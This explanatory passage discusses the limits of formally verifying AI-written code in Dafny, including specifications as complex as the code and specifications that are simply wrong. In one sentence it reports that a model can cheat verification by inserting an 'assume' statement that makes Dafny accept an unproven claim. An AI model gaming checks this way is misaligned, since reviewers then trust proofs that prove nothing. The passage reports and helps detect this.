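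Some specifications are hardly simpler than the program. For a program that counts the different values in a sorted list, an expert specified the answer as the size of the set of those values. Claude Opus 4.5 instead defined a function that steps through the list and compares each value with its neighbour, so a person who checks that definition is more or less reviewing code again.

Faria and colleagues recommend inspecting generated solutions by hand, because a model can cheat by inserting an "assume" statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. Ordinary software could find most of these statements by searching the file for the word.

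For research code, the harder problem is often that the specification is wrong. A proof could show that the uncertainty function computes a standard deviation for every possible set of readings, but the researcher who needed a standard error would still have the wrong number. She might notice the mistake more easily in a one-line formula than in five lines of Python, if she knows which formula she needs. A proof also can't catch faults that depend on something outside the program, such as the wrong labels GPT-4 used for NOAA's weather database.
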